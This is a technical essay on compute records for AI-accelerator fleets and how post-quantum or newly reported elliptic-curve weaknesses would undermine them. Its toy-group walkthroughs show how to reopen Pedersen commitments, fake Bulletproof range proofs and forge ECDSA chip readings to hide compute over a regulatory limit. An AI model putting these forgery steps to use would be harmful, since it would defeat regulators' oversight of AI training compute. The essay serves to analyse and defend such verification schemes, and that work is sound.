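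Eight technology companies endorsed the call that day, including Cloudflare. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had been briefed on something that was "a big deal". He told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

British officials then confirmed that the discovery was real. According to a report in The Register, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, they described a previously undisclosed finding about cryptography in use and said there was "no immediate threat". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to migrate quickly.

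On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they were the source. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, leave NIST's post-quantum standards unaffected and pose no immediate threat to the public. They also said the flaws were unrelated to Anthropic's papers on lattice cryptography from earlier that week. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) had linked those papers to the NSA's warning. Both companies now plan to migrate their own systems by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

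The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. According to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), they also didn't disclose which algorithms are affected, what resources an attack would take, or whether it would need a quantum computer.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) reported on 8 December that Anthropic found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI reproduced much of the result in November. A technical paper is unlikely to follow soon. Mowshowitz's *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026) says that the government asked the leading AI companies to pause this research and that they complied. Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) describes the pause as a shutdown that the NSA imposed, and adds that the agency has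 proposed rules for future work.

### Competing readings

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda published the most detailed interpretation, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, within hours of the NSA's warning. Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These include P-256 and Curve25519, a popular alternative.

Valsorda first argues that the attack runs on ordinary computers. A better quantum algorithm would not be a threat until a machine existed that could run it, and the agencies mentioned no progress on such machines.

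The rest of the argument depends on the wording of the NSA's technical advisory, which told operators to look for algorithms missing from its two approved lists, CNSA 1.0 and CNSA 2.0. Its examples included all elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, the signature scheme EdDSA (mostly used with Curve25519), and pairing-based cryptography (which mostly uses groups of about 256 bits). Operators who can't yet get post-quantum certificates may use P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA in the meantime, or in some cases 2,048-bit RSA for old equipment. Valsorda noticed that the advisory includes the 256-bit curves among the algorithms to find but not among the stopgaps.

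The NSA also dropped its objection to a hybrid of ML-KEM and Curve25519, which Valsorda takes as a sign of haste. Using the hybrid doesn't imply that Curve25519 is sound, because an attacker would have to break both halves.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced that the warning points to a new attack. The NSA's earlier guidance specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same choices would have appeared with or without one. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) summarises a similar objection from the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, that the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved suite a decade ago, so leaving it out again is weak evidence of a break. Hurst suspects that the urgency reflects how slowly the government replaces its systems. Some federal internet domains, for example, still lack a security feature that was due in December 2009.

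This objection greatly weakens the inference from the lists, but it doesn't affect Valsorda's argument that the attack is non-quantum, and it doesn't explain what the AI companies found.

*Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. Wang suspects that the NSA dropped P-256 in 2015 because it already knew of an expensive but feasible attack on 256-bit curves, and that it is warning the public now because AI models can find the attack too. Wang has no direct evidence for this. If the suspicion is correct, 256-bit curves were broken at least a decade ago, and the NSA has been able to exploit the break ever since.

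Better evidence comes from outside the advisory. The companies say that moving to post-quantum cryptography solves the problem, so the weakness is presumably in the older public-key methods it replaces. Nearly all of these depend on either factoring, as RSA does, or discrete logarithms. Wang cites a Financial Times report that RSA is unaffected, which would leave discrete logarithms.

On 3 December the cryptographer Bruce Schneier updated *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026). As int08h quotes the update, a "reliable source" had said that P-256 was broken. Schneier didn't know the details and warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. To a cryptographer, an attack that takes 2¹¹⁰ steps instead of 2¹²⁸ is a break, even though nobody could carry it out.

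The same day, Google's Chrome security team announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' keys. Any site that relies on such a key will need a new certificate within about three months. This is stronger evidence than the wording of an advisory, because Google is placing a real burden on website owners and singled out one curve. Google may also know more than the public, since Mowshowitz lists it with Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that told the NSA about faster-than-expected progress.

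Together, these reports make some weakness in P-256 likely, but they provide much less evidence about its size. Valsorda reads the phrase "immediate and widespread" as a hint that the attack is barely practical and that few organisations could afford it, but that is also a guess.

### Why commitments may fail before chip signatures

With a non-quantum attack, the time until the break in Mosca's inequality no longer depends only on progress in quantum hardware. Such an attack could also break some curves much earlier than others. A 384-bit curve would delay a quantum attack only slightly, but it could delay a non-quantum attack far longer.

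How large depends on the kind of attack. For illustration, suppose that a new method solves a discrete logarithm on a 256-bit curve in 2⁸⁰ steps, roughly the traditional limit of what a very rich attacker could afford. Nobody has published such a figure. The cost on a 384-bit curve would then be:

| Kind of attack | 256-bit curve | 384-bit curve |
|---|---|---|
| Best general method published so far | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁹² |
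| Hypothetical: exploits a peculiarity of one 256-bit curve | 2⁸⁰ | 2¹⁹² |
| Hypothetical: cost is a fixed power of the group's size | 2⁸⁰ | 2¹²⁰ |
| Hypothetical: cost grows more slowly, as in classic factoring methods | 2⁸⁰ | about 2¹⁰² |

For the last row, the computation required grows as exp(*c*√(ln *n* · ln ln *n*)), where *n* is the number of points in the group and *c* is a constant. In all three hypothetical cases, the 384-bit curve remains infeasible to break, at least until somebody improves the attack. A method whose required computation barely grew with the size of the group would break both curves.

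A compute record may well use both sizes. Many chips sign with P-384, while common Bulletproof software uses groups of about 256 bits, built on Curve25519 or Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1. In such a record, the Pedersen commitments and range proofs could fail while the signatures remained secure. An inspector could still be sure which chip signed a commitment, but could not be sure that the operator was opening it to the count the chip measured.

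It is unclear whether the reported weakness affects those groups. Schneier's source named only P-256, though int08h mentions an anonymous source who also named Curve25519. Chrome's decision doesn't settle the question, because public certificate authorities don't sign website certificates with Curve25519 keys. A flaw specific to P-256 would not affect most Bulletproofs, but it would expose any chips that sign with P-256.

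It also matters what the attacker needs besides a public key, and int08h suggests three possibilities:

- **Many signatures from one device.** Each chip in the reference fleet produces 2,190 signed readings in six years, so a P-256 signing key might be exposed. Pedersen commitments would be safe, because they involve no signatures. This possibility fits poorly with the companies' statement that the flaws are in the underlying mathematics.
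- **A huge table computed in advance.** The attacker would pay the main cost once per curve, and each further key on that curve would be cheap.
- **Nothing else.** Every public key and every pair of Pedersen points on an affected curve would be open to attack.

A fleet's commitments all share two public points, so the operator could falsify the totals with only one discrete logarithm. Forging signed readings from the whole fleet would take one per chip. If attacks are "not widespread" because they are very expensive, that is therefore less reassuring for commitments than for signatures.

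Operators could move the commitments and range proofs to P-384 as a stopgap. A commitment would grow from 32 bytes to 49 and a Bulletproof from 672 bytes to 1,024. If the chips also switched from 64-byte signatures to P-384's 96-byte signatures, the reference fleet's six-year record would grow from 21 gigabytes to about 32, which is still easy to store. The harder part would be writing and checking Bulletproof software for the larger curve. The change would protect only new records, until a quantum computer arrived.

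### Migration deadlines in force

Governments had set their migration deadlines before the December disclosures, mainly with quantum computers in mind.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14412, June 2026 | US federal government | Brings the main deadline forward from 2035 to 2030 |
| Budget office memorandum M-26-15, June 2026 | Federal agencies, except for national security systems | Priority systems: key establishment by 2030, signatures in 2031. Remaining systems: 2035 |
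| CNSA 2.0 | Owners of national security systems and, through purchasing rules, their suppliers | New purchases from 1 January 2027. Only quantum-resistant firmware signatures by 2030 |
| NIST IR 8547, 2024 draft | Federal agencies, through M-26-15 | No elliptic-curve signatures of any size after 2035 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre timetable | Nobody formally, as it is guidance | Most important migration work by 1 January 2031 |

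The US dates look inconsistent. Otto says the executive order moves the deadline for *completing* the federal transition to 2030. But in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the memorandum that implements the order, Vought (2026) asks agencies to remove as much quantum risk "as feasible" by the end of 2030 and gives them until 2035 for lower-priority systems. In practice, 2030 is the deadline for protecting the most sensitive secrets, and the deadline for signatures is a year later.

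The other inconsistency is in the deadlines for old national security equipment. *CNSA 2.0* (2026), written before the executive order, sets a 2033 deadline for updating or replacing legacy systems. In October 2026 the NSA announced that legacy systems unable to support quantum-resistant algorithms must be retired by 2030. Suppliers should plan for the 2030 deadline because it is newer and comes from the agency responsible.

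None of these rules directly binds a private company that runs AI accelerators. They could still affect the chips it buys, since a manufacturer that wants to sell to national security customers must support CNSA 2.0 from January 2027 and may not want to design a separate product for everyone else. A company that voluntarily followed the federal timetable for signatures would also have to deal with chips still in service at the deadline, because an accelerator installed at the end of 2026 with a six-year life would run until the end of 2032.

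The deadlines also fit signatures better than commitments. Vought's list of vulnerable algorithms includes elliptic-curve signatures but not Pedersen commitments or Bulletproofs, although a footnote encourages agencies to distrust any public-key method not known to resist quantum computers. An operator can replace elliptic-curve signatures with a NIST standard such as ML-DSA, but NIST has no post-quantum standard for commitments or range proofs, so those parts of a compute record have no approved replacement.

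## One committed compute total after discrete logarithms become solvable

Operators may still be using Pedersen commitments and Bulletproofs when discrete logarithms become solvable. An operator who can compute a single discrete logarithm can then open a commitment to a total over the limit as if it were a total within the limit. The calculation is the same on a real curve as in a toy group of 101 points, where it can be done by hand.

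### Opening one commitment to two totals

Suppose a regulator allows 50 units of computing in a quarter and the operator's chips do 60. The chips' signed commitments add up to a commitment C to 60 with randomness 25. The public points are G and H, and H = 17G, though nobody knows the 17 yet. All numbers wrap around at 101, so

C = 60G + 25H = (60 + 17 × 25)G = 485G = 81G

Before discrete logarithms become solvable, the operator can open C only as 60. Afterwards, the operator can compute *a* = 17 and open C as 30 with randomness 3, because 30 + 17 × 3 is also 81. This opening passes verification, so a total that violated the limit now appears compliant.

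Two openings give the same commitment whenever *m* + *ar* = *m*′ + *ar*′ (mod *n*), where *n* is the number of points in the group. The operator can therefore choose any new number *m*′ and use

*r*′ = *r* + (*m* − *m*′)/*a*

Dividing by *a* here means multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *a*. The inverse of 17 is 6, because 17 × 6 = 102, which is 1 more than 101. The rule gives 25 + 30 × 6 = 205, which wraps around to 3. *Break*, a programming notebook by duyuefeng0708, runs the same attack in a group of up to a million points and opens a commitment to 42 as 99, 0, 1,000 and several other numbers. On a 256-bit curve, the only hard step is finding *a*.

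The operator doesn't have to forge any chip signatures, because the chips signed the commitments and those haven't changed. Asking for the individual readings wouldn't expose the fraud either. The operator can use the same *a* to halve every chip's count, and the new openings will add up to the new total.

An outsider who doesn't know the original opening can attack an honest operator in a similar way. The outsider computes the discrete logarithm of C, which is 81. To make the total look like 90, they set *r*′ = (81 − 90) × 6 = −54, which wraps around to 47. This opening is also valid, so once discrete logarithms are solvable, a rival could make a compliant operator appear to have exceeded its limit.

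If an auditor received the true opening before the break and the operator later presents a different one, the auditor can calculate *a* from the pair: (60 − 30)/(3 − 25) = 17. This proves somebody has solved the discrete logarithm. The auditor also needs evidence of when the original opening arrived, because the calculation doesn't prove which opening came first.

### How a Bulletproof works

The operator may never open the total and rely on a range proof instead. If the limit is 50 and the honest total is 45, the operator has to show that the difference, 5, isn't negative. A four-bit proof would show that it lies between 0 and 15. With the lowest bit first, 5 has the bits (1, 0, 1, 0), because 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 1 × 4 + 0 × 8 = 5.

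*Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2018) expresses a range proof as conditions on two lists. The first list contains the bits, and the second contains each bit minus 1. The prover has to show that the bits, weighted by 1, 2, 4 and so on, add up to the committed number, and that each bit times its partner in the second list is 0, which is true only if the bit is 0 or 1. Without this last condition, a prover could commit to −10 and give its "bits" as (−10, 0, 0, 0).

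The verifier must not see the bits, so the prover puts both lists into a vector commitment, which is a Pedersen commitment to many numbers at once. For a 64-bit proof it is

A = *α*H + *a*₁G₁ + … + *a*₆₄G₆₄ + *b*₁H₁ + … + *b*₆₄H₆₄

where *α* is random, the *a*'s are the bits and the *b*'s are their partners. The 128 additional points are public, and nobody knows how to write one in terms of the others. All 128 numbers end up in a single 32-byte point.

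The verifier then chooses random numbers that combine all 129 conditions into one equation. If even one condition is false, the combined equation will almost certainly fail. The equation involves the inner product of two lists, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The prover masks the lists with random numbers so that they reveal nothing about the bits. Sending the masked lists to the verifier at this point would make the whole proof 4,320 bytes long.

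The inner-product argument shortens it by repeatedly folding each list in half. For example, take the unmasked lists (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 4, 8), whose inner product is 5, and use ordinary fractions:

1. The prover multiplies the left half of each list by the right half of the other. This gives (1, 0)·(4, 8) = 4 and (1, 0)·(1, 2) = 1. The prover sends a point that fixes each result.
2. The verifier chooses a random number *x*, say 2.
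3. The prover folds the first list into 2 × (1, 0) + ½ × (1, 0) = (2.5, 0) and the second into ½ × (1, 2) + 2 × (4, 8) = (8.5, 17).
4. The new inner product is 2.5 × 8.5 = 21.25. It should equal the old one plus *x*² times the first cross product and 1/*x*² times the second, and it does: 5 + 4 × 4 + ¼ × 1 = 21.25.

A prover who lied about the 5 would have had to choose the cross products before knowing *x*, so the sums would almost certainly not match. The prover and verifier also fold the public points, so they still have a commitment to the shorter lists. In the real protocol, the fractions are inverses in the group's arithmetic and *x* has about 256 bits.

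Six rounds reduce 64 entries to one, and each round adds two points to the proof. The prover also sends four points for the earlier commitments and five ordinary numbers, including the last entry of each list. That makes 12 + 4 + 5 = 21 items of 32 bytes each, or 672 bytes. Points on Bitcoin's curve need one extra bit each, and Bünz and colleagues measured a proof of 675 bytes on that curve. It took 29 milliseconds to make and 3.9 milliseconds to check. A newer version, Blockstream's *Bulletproofs++*, needs 416 bytes but still depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute.

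In an archive no verifier is present to choose random numbers, so the prover calculates them by hashing everything sent so far. This hash has to include the commitment that the proof is about. An early version of the Bulletproofs paper described this step incorrectly, and software that left the commitment out of the hash could accept proofs of false statements. The security company Trail of Bits reported the mistake, and the paper now contains a correction. An inspector should therefore check whether an old proof's hash included the commitment, even if nobody could compute discrete logarithms when the operator made the proof.

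### Two ways to prove a false total

Bünz and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably convince the verifier must know either a valid opening whose bits are each 0 or 1, or a relation between the public points, such as H = 17G. Before the break nobody can find such a relation, so a convincing prover must know a valid opening. After the break this reasoning fails because a prover can find a relation. Cryptographers use the term "argument" for a proof that is reliable only if the prover's computing power is limited.

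The easiest way to cheat is to first reopen the commitment C as 30 instead of 60. The difference from the limit is then 20, and the operator runs ordinary Bulletproof software on it to produce a valid proof about a total that the chips never measured. No test could detect this, because an operator whose total really was 30 could have produced the same proof.

The operator can also keep the opening unchanged and fake the proof. The true difference is 50 − 60 = −10, which no list of 64 bits can represent, so the operator uses the bits of 0 instead and follows the protocol. One of the verifier's checks compares these bits with the commitment, and its two sides now differ by a multiple of G. Since H = 17G, the operator can rewrite that difference as a multiple of H. For instance, 10G is the same point as 60H. The operator then adjusts one of the random-looking numbers in the proof to cancel the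 difference, and the check passes.

Both methods need only the discrete logarithm between G and H. The second would work even if the operator had used a commitment that nobody can open to a different value, so replacing the commitments without replacing the range proofs wouldn't be enough.

A similar flaw has already occurred in a voting system, without any quantum computer. *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) examined the code of an internet voting system that Scytl built with Swiss Post. Its servers shuffled encrypted votes and had to prove that they hadn't changed any. The proofs used vector commitments like the one above, but each server made its own public points by multiplying a known point by secret random numbers. A server that kept those numbers would know every relation between its points.

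Lewis, Pereira and Teague used such relations to alter votes in sample proofs they published. The votes (2, 2, 3, 7) went in, (2, 3, 3, 7) came out, and the verification software accepted the result. They saw no evidence that anyone had introduced the flaw on purpose, and they concluded that no change to the audit could reveal whether anyone had used it.

The standard remedy is to derive the points from a hash function, so that nobody knows how they are related. A compute record should do this, and inspectors should check it, because an operator who chose H as a known multiple of G could cheat from the first day. This precaution stops working once discrete logarithms become solvable, since Shor's algorithm finds the relation however the operator chose the points.

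### Sorting old records by date

Some old Bulletproofs remain useful after discrete logarithms become solvable, because their soundness depends on what the prover could compute when making them. Suppose an inspector in 2045 has a range proof and reliable evidence that it was made in 2028, when the operator could not compute discrete logarithms. The proof still shows that the operator knew in 2028 an opening of C to a value within the limit.

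A range proof made before the break shows that the operator knew an opening of C within the limit. It doesn't show that this opening was the true total, because a Pedersen commitment fits every number, so C fits 60 as well as 45. To learn what the chips measured, the inspector also needs the chip signatures from that time. Each chip checked its commitment against its own counter before signing, so the operator knew how to open every commitment to the true count, and therefore how to open their sum to the true total. Since the operator couldn't have known two different openings of C before the break, the opening in the range proof must have been the true one.

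| Item in the archive | Reliably dated before the break | Undated, or dated after the break |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment alone | Its value existed by that date, but it shows nothing about the number | Nothing about the number |
| Opening | The only number to which the operator could then open the commitment | Nothing by itself |
| Bulletproof | The operator then knew an opening within the range | Nothing |

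An undated Bulletproof belongs in the right-hand column even if it is genuine. The checking software accepts both a genuine proof from 2028 and a forgery from 2045, and nothing in the proof shows its age. The inspector needs separate evidence of the date, such as a timestamp that doesn't depend on discrete logarithms, rather than a date the operator typed into the file.

A proof that is still credible after the break shows only what it showed originally. If the true total was 45, the old proof shows only that it was at most 50, so the operator could now open the commitment as 30 without contradicting the proof. This would matter if a later investigation needed the exact total, for example to add up several quarters in search of a chained training run. The operator also could no longer give the regulator a convincing new proof that the total had been under 40.

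Bünz and colleagues warn that a cryptocurrency user could create a commitment today and wait for quantum computers before opening it to a larger amount. A fleet operator might similarly plan to go over the compute limit, publish the commitments on time and delay the range proof for as long as possible. Regulators should require a dated proof every quarter and treat a missing one as a violation, because a proof that arrives years late may have arrived after discrete logarithms became solvable.

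Strictly, a proof is reliable if its maker couldn't compute discrete logarithms and had no help from anyone who could. A secret capability at an intelligence agency wouldn't invalidate a private company's proof unless the agency shared it. But an inspector can seldom establish who had such help, so it is safer to trust only proofs made before the earliest date when anybody might have been able to break the curve. If the reports of a weakness in 256-bit curves are right, that date could be earlier than most forecasts for quantum computers suggest.

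### Why the hidden totals stay hidden

Quantum computers would not reveal the amounts inside Pedersen commitments, although some people expect them to. A commitment's binding depends on discrete logarithms being hard to solve, but its hiding does not. *Post-quantum confidential transactions* (Communitycoins, 2026), a message to a cryptography mailing list, wrongly claims that hiding depends on discrete logarithms and therefore "falls to Shor's algorithm". The message is right that a quantum-resistant currency needs a different commitment, but the reason is that quantum computers would make forgery possible.

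The toy example shows why. After the break, a rival who copied the record can calculate that C = 81G and H = 17G. That leaves one equation, *m* + 17*r* = 81 (mod 101), with two unknowns. Every total from 0 to 100 has exactly one matching random value:

| Possible total *m* | Random value *r* that gives C = 81G |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82 |
| 30 | 3 |
| 60 | 25 |
| 100 | 88 |

The operator was equally likely to choose any of these random values, so if the rival thought a total of 60 was twice as likely as 30 before seeing C, it is still twice as likely afterwards. Pedersen introduced the scheme in 1991, in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, to divide a secret among several people so that a group below a set size learns nothing about it, however much computing power the group has.

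The Bulletproof range proof preserves this protection because it reveals only that the number is in the range, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. The fraud described above is undetectable for the same reason. A proof that distinguished a total of 30 from a total of 45 would leak information about an honest operator's count.

A commitment keeps its total hidden only if its random value *r* is fresh, unpredictable and secret. If an operator uses the same *r* for one chip on two days, subtracting the commitments cancels *r*H and leaves (*m*₁ − *m*₂)G. A chip-day is at most about 86.4 million units, so an ordinary computer could find the difference by trying every possibility, even before discrete logarithms become solvable in general.

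The reference fleet also needs 219 million random values, and an operator might generate them all from one short secret seed. The commitments would then no longer hide the counts perfectly, because a rival with unlimited computing power could try every seed until the counts looked plausible. With a good hash function and a 256-bit seed, that search would remain infeasible for a quantum computer. The greater danger is still that a rival intercepted the openings while they were protected by encryption that fails once discrete logarithms become solvable.

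### Why no commitment has both properties, and what ElGamal chooses

A commitment scheme can't be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If it is perfectly hiding, every commitment must fit every possible number, since otherwise seeing the commitment would rule some numbers out. Someone with unlimited computing power could then find two openings by trying all the random values, so the binding isn't perfect. In a perfectly binding scheme, each commitment fits only one number, which the same search would reveal. The online chapter *Commitment Schemes* gives a stronger theorem, that no scheme can have both properties against an attacker with unlimited computing power, even allowing a negligible chance of failure.

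The theorem still allows a scheme to have both properties against realistic attackers. A commitment made by hashing a number together with a long random value is neither perfectly hiding nor perfectly binding, but a quantum computer gives little help in attacking it. (The *Break* notebook mistakenly lists hash commitments as perfectly binding. Some inputs must collide, because a hash has a fixed length and there are far more possible inputs than outputs.) However, hash commitments can't be added together like Pedersen commitments, so nobody could combine the chips' commitments into a total without further proofs.

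ElGamal commitments do add up, and they are perfectly binding. An ElGamal commitment is a Pedersen commitment with a second point:

(*m*G + *r*H, *r*G)

In the toy example, the pair is (81G, 25G). The second point fits only *r* = 25, and the first point then fits only *m* = 60. An operator who wanted to claim 30 would have to change the second point to 3G, and anyone could notice the change.

Before the break, the number is hidden because nobody can tell which multiple of H belongs with the second point. After the break, a rival who knows *a* = 17 multiplies the second point by 17 and subtracts the result from the first:

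81G − 17 × 25G = 81G − 21G = 60G

The rival then compares 60G with a list of small multiples of G to recover the number 60. For the reference fleet, a single discrete logarithm and a table of 86.4 million points would reveal all 219 million daily readings. The second points would also add 7 gigabytes to the record, a minor drawback compared with revealing the readings.

Even if the commitment is perfectly binding, an operator who knows *a* can still fake a Bulletproof. Bünz and colleagues suggest adapting an older kind of range proof and using ElGamal commitments in every step, which would make the proof sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Without ElGamal, the older proof takes about 3.8 kilobytes, compared with 672 bytes for a Bulletproof, and the second point in each ElGamal commitment would make it somewhat longer. The extra size would be a serious problem for a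 cryptocurrency with millions of payments, but not for an operator who makes 24 range proofs in six years.

For cryptocurrencies, Bünz and colleagues consider binding more important than hiding. Someone who can reopen commitments can create money undetected, which would make the currency worthless, while a loss of privacy mainly harms the people whose payments become visible. Compute records differ because a regulator can arrange for range proofs to be dated before the break but can't recall a record that a rival has already copied. Pedersen commitments with dated proofs are therefore better if the operator's daily counts will still be sensitive after the break. ElGamal commitments would be better if the counts lose their value within a few years, or if nobody can be relied on to date the proofs in time.

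An operator can also start with Pedersen commitments and convert them to ElGamal commitments later by publishing *r*G for each one. The operator has to do this before discrete logarithms become solvable, because afterwards a dishonest operator could publish a false value, such as 3G instead of 25G. Some cryptocurrency designs avoid this deadline by creating a second commitment, to *r*, along with each original commitment.

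## Signing keys built into accelerators

An old range proof is useful only together with the chips' signatures from the same period. An operator can replace its commitment software at any time, but the manufacturer fixes a chip's signing key in the silicon before sale. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already use such keys for attestation and could sign compute readings with them too.

### How NVIDIA's GPUs identify themselves

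During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different private key into each GPU's fuses, which are tiny links that can be set only once. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the H100, describes this key as "unique and immutable". Only one small security processor inside the GPU can read it. The study relies partly on NVIDIA's patents because most of the design is secret. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) confirms that Blackwell and Hopper GPUs have a fused key and run only firmware signed by NVIDIA.

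The GPU signs attestation statements with a second key, the attestation key, rather than with the fused key. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the process in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. When the GPU starts, it measures its firmware and security fuses and derives the attestation key from those measurements. The fused key then signs the attestation key's certificate, a document that ties a public key to its holder. To check a statement, a verifier follows a chain of five certificates, from the attestation key through the device, the factory authority and the GPU model to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because a dishonest operator could substitute a false one.

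All of these keys reportedly use the P-384 curve. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists P-384 signatures for every component that attests on the switch tray of a GB200 system, including the chips that connect the GPUs. That document doesn't cover the GPUs. Their identity keys are also elliptic-curve, but the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur doesn't cover signature algorithms.

Little of this can change after the sale. NVIDIA can update the firmware, and some Hopper GPUs can set more fuses to disable faulty memory channels. According to NVIDIA, that repair changes the chip's measurements and can make attestation fail, but it doesn't give the chip a new key. NVIDIA (2025) doesn't support third-party certificates for the separate security chips on its boards, so an operator can't install a replacement identity there either.

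### Forging a reading

P-384 signatures use a scheme called ECDSA. As before, *a* is the private key, Q = *a*G the public key and *n* the number of points in the group. The signer hashes the reading to get *h*, picks a random number *k*, takes *r* from the *x*-coordinate of the point *k*G, and computes

*s* = (*h* + *ra*)/*k* (mod *n*)

The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*), two numbers of 48 bytes each. Anyone can check it by computing (*h*/*s*)G + (*r*/*s*)Q and seeing whether the *x*-coordinate gives *r*. It does for a valid signature, because (*h* + *ra*)/*s* = *k*, so the sum is *k*G.

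Once somebody can compute discrete logarithms, they can forge a reading in four steps without touching the chip:

1. Read the public key Q from the chip's certificate.
2. Compute *a* from Q.
3. Write a false reading with the chip's serial number, any date and any commitment.
4. Hash it and sign the hash with *a*.

In a toy group of 101 points, suppose the public key is 23G and the false reading hashes to 60. The forger finds the private key *a* = 23 and picks *k* = 5. If the *x*-coordinate of 5G is 7, then *s* = (60 + 7 × 23)/5 = 24 (mod 101). The verifier computes 60/24 = 53 and 7/24 = 55 (mod 101), and then 53G + 55 × 23G = 1318G = 5G. The *x*-coordinate of 5G is 7, so the signature is valid, and the chip would have produced the same signature with the same *k*.

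The most useful key for a forger to break on an NVIDIA GPU is the one fused into the chip. The forger can then use it to certify their own attestation key, regardless of which firmware the GPU was running.

An operator who can open Pedersen commitments to different values doesn't need to forge signatures, so forgery matters mainly if the commitments remain binding, or if somebody wants to add a reading or replace one entirely. A forger can rebuild all the later daily files, so the hashes that link them don't prevent forgery unless an outsider has kept a copy of one of the original hashes.

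### The root key, and why revocation doesn't help

Losing the manufacturer's root key would be worse than losing any single chip's key. On Google's assumed quantum computer, breaking one P-384 key would take about an hour and a half, so breaking all 100,000 keys in the reference fleet one by one would take about 17 years. A forger who broke the root key could certify any number of new keys after that single calculation.

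In the hierarchy NVIDIA describes for the security chips in its switch trays, the root certifies an intermediate authority at headquarters, which certifies authorities for the factories, and these certify the devices. NVIDIA publishes the certificates at the top of a similar hierarchy for its newest trays in *NDIS Platform Root Certificate*, so an attacker could download the public key. With the matching private key, they could create a false factory authority and certify a second key for a real serial number, or certify chips that never existed. An operator could use a second key to replace high readings with low ones, and a rival could use invented chips to add records of computation that never took place.

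Stealing keys physically doesn't scale the same way. Garrett (2026, *What do we do with keys?*) guesses that extracting a private key from a TPM, a security chip found in most servers, costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If an accelerator key cost $20,000 to extract, extracting every key in the reference fleet would cost $2 billion.

A regulator can limit the damage by collecting every chip's public key while P-384 is still secure and keeping reliable evidence of when it did so. The list for the reference fleet would take about 5 megabytes. The regulator could then spot a second key for a known serial number, so a forger would have to break the chips' keys one at a time.

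The key that signs firmware is a separate danger. If it depends on elliptic curves or RSA, an operator with a quantum computer able to break it could load counterfeit firmware into genuine chips. That firmware could report false counts or make the chip sign backdated records, even if the chip's own signing key were quantum-resistant. As *CNSA 2.0* explains, the NSA put firmware signatures first in its timetable because the firmware check is among the hardest parts of a device to update after deployment.

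The usual response to a compromised key is to revoke its certificate. Verifiers use an online NVIDIA service to check that each certificate in the chain is still valid. If one isn't, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. That works for a live check, but suppose NVIDIA revokes its root certificate in 2040 and an inspector has readings dated 2028. Rejecting every reading under that root would discard the honest evidence, but accepting those dated before 2040 would also let in forgeries, because a forger can write 2028 on a reading made in 2041.

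To prevent replay of old statements, a verifier using NVIDIA's attestation can send a fresh random number, which the chip signs along with its measurements. This proves that the chip signed after the verifier chose the number. It doesn't prove that the chip signed before elliptic-curve signatures were broken, which is what an inspector looking at an archive needs to know.

### Hash-based signatures

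The simplest replacements for elliptic-curve signatures need only a hash function. To sign a single digit from 0 to 15, the signer picks a secret random value, hashes it 15 times in a row and publishes the result. To sign a 5, the signer reveals the value after five hashes. A verifier hashes it ten more times and compares the result with the published one.

Anyone could hash the revealed value four more times and claim that the signer had signed a 9. To prevent this, the signer uses a second chain of hashes for a checksum equal to 15 minus the digit. Signing a 5 reveals the value at position 10 on the second chain. Claiming a 9 would require the value at position 6, and nobody can run the hash backwards from 10 to 6.

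The signer can safely use these two chains only once. If the signer later uses them to sign a 12, that reveals position 12 on the first chain and position 3 on the second. A forger can then reach every position from 5 upwards on the first chain and from 3 upwards on the second, which is enough to sign any digit from 5 to 12. Real signatures have dozens of digits, so the forger has to try many variants of a false message until every digit falls in the exposed range, but each reuse of the key makes that search easier.

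A Merkle tree combines many one-time keys under one public key. With four keys, the signer hashes each one-time public key to get L₀, L₁, L₂ and L₃, hashes these in pairs, and hashes the two results together to get the root. The root serves as the public key for all four. A signature made with the third key includes L₃ and the hash of L₀ and L₁. The verifier computes L₂ from the signature and combines it with those two hashes to recompute the root.

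LMS is a standard scheme of this kind. With 192-bit hashes and a tree of 32,768 keys, a signature takes 1,620 bytes: 1,224 for 51 chains, 360 for the path to the root and 36 for other data. An accelerator needs 2,190 signatures for six years of daily readings, so one tree is more than enough.

The chip must keep track of which keys it has used, which is difficult. If the power fails after the chip signs but before it saves its counter, it may use the same key again after the reset. Restoring an old copy of its memory would have the same effect. A data centre's operator controls the power and has a motive to cause key reuse deliberately. The chip should therefore advance the counter before it signs, and store it where nobody can turn it back. A row of 2,190 fuses, one for each reading, would be enough.

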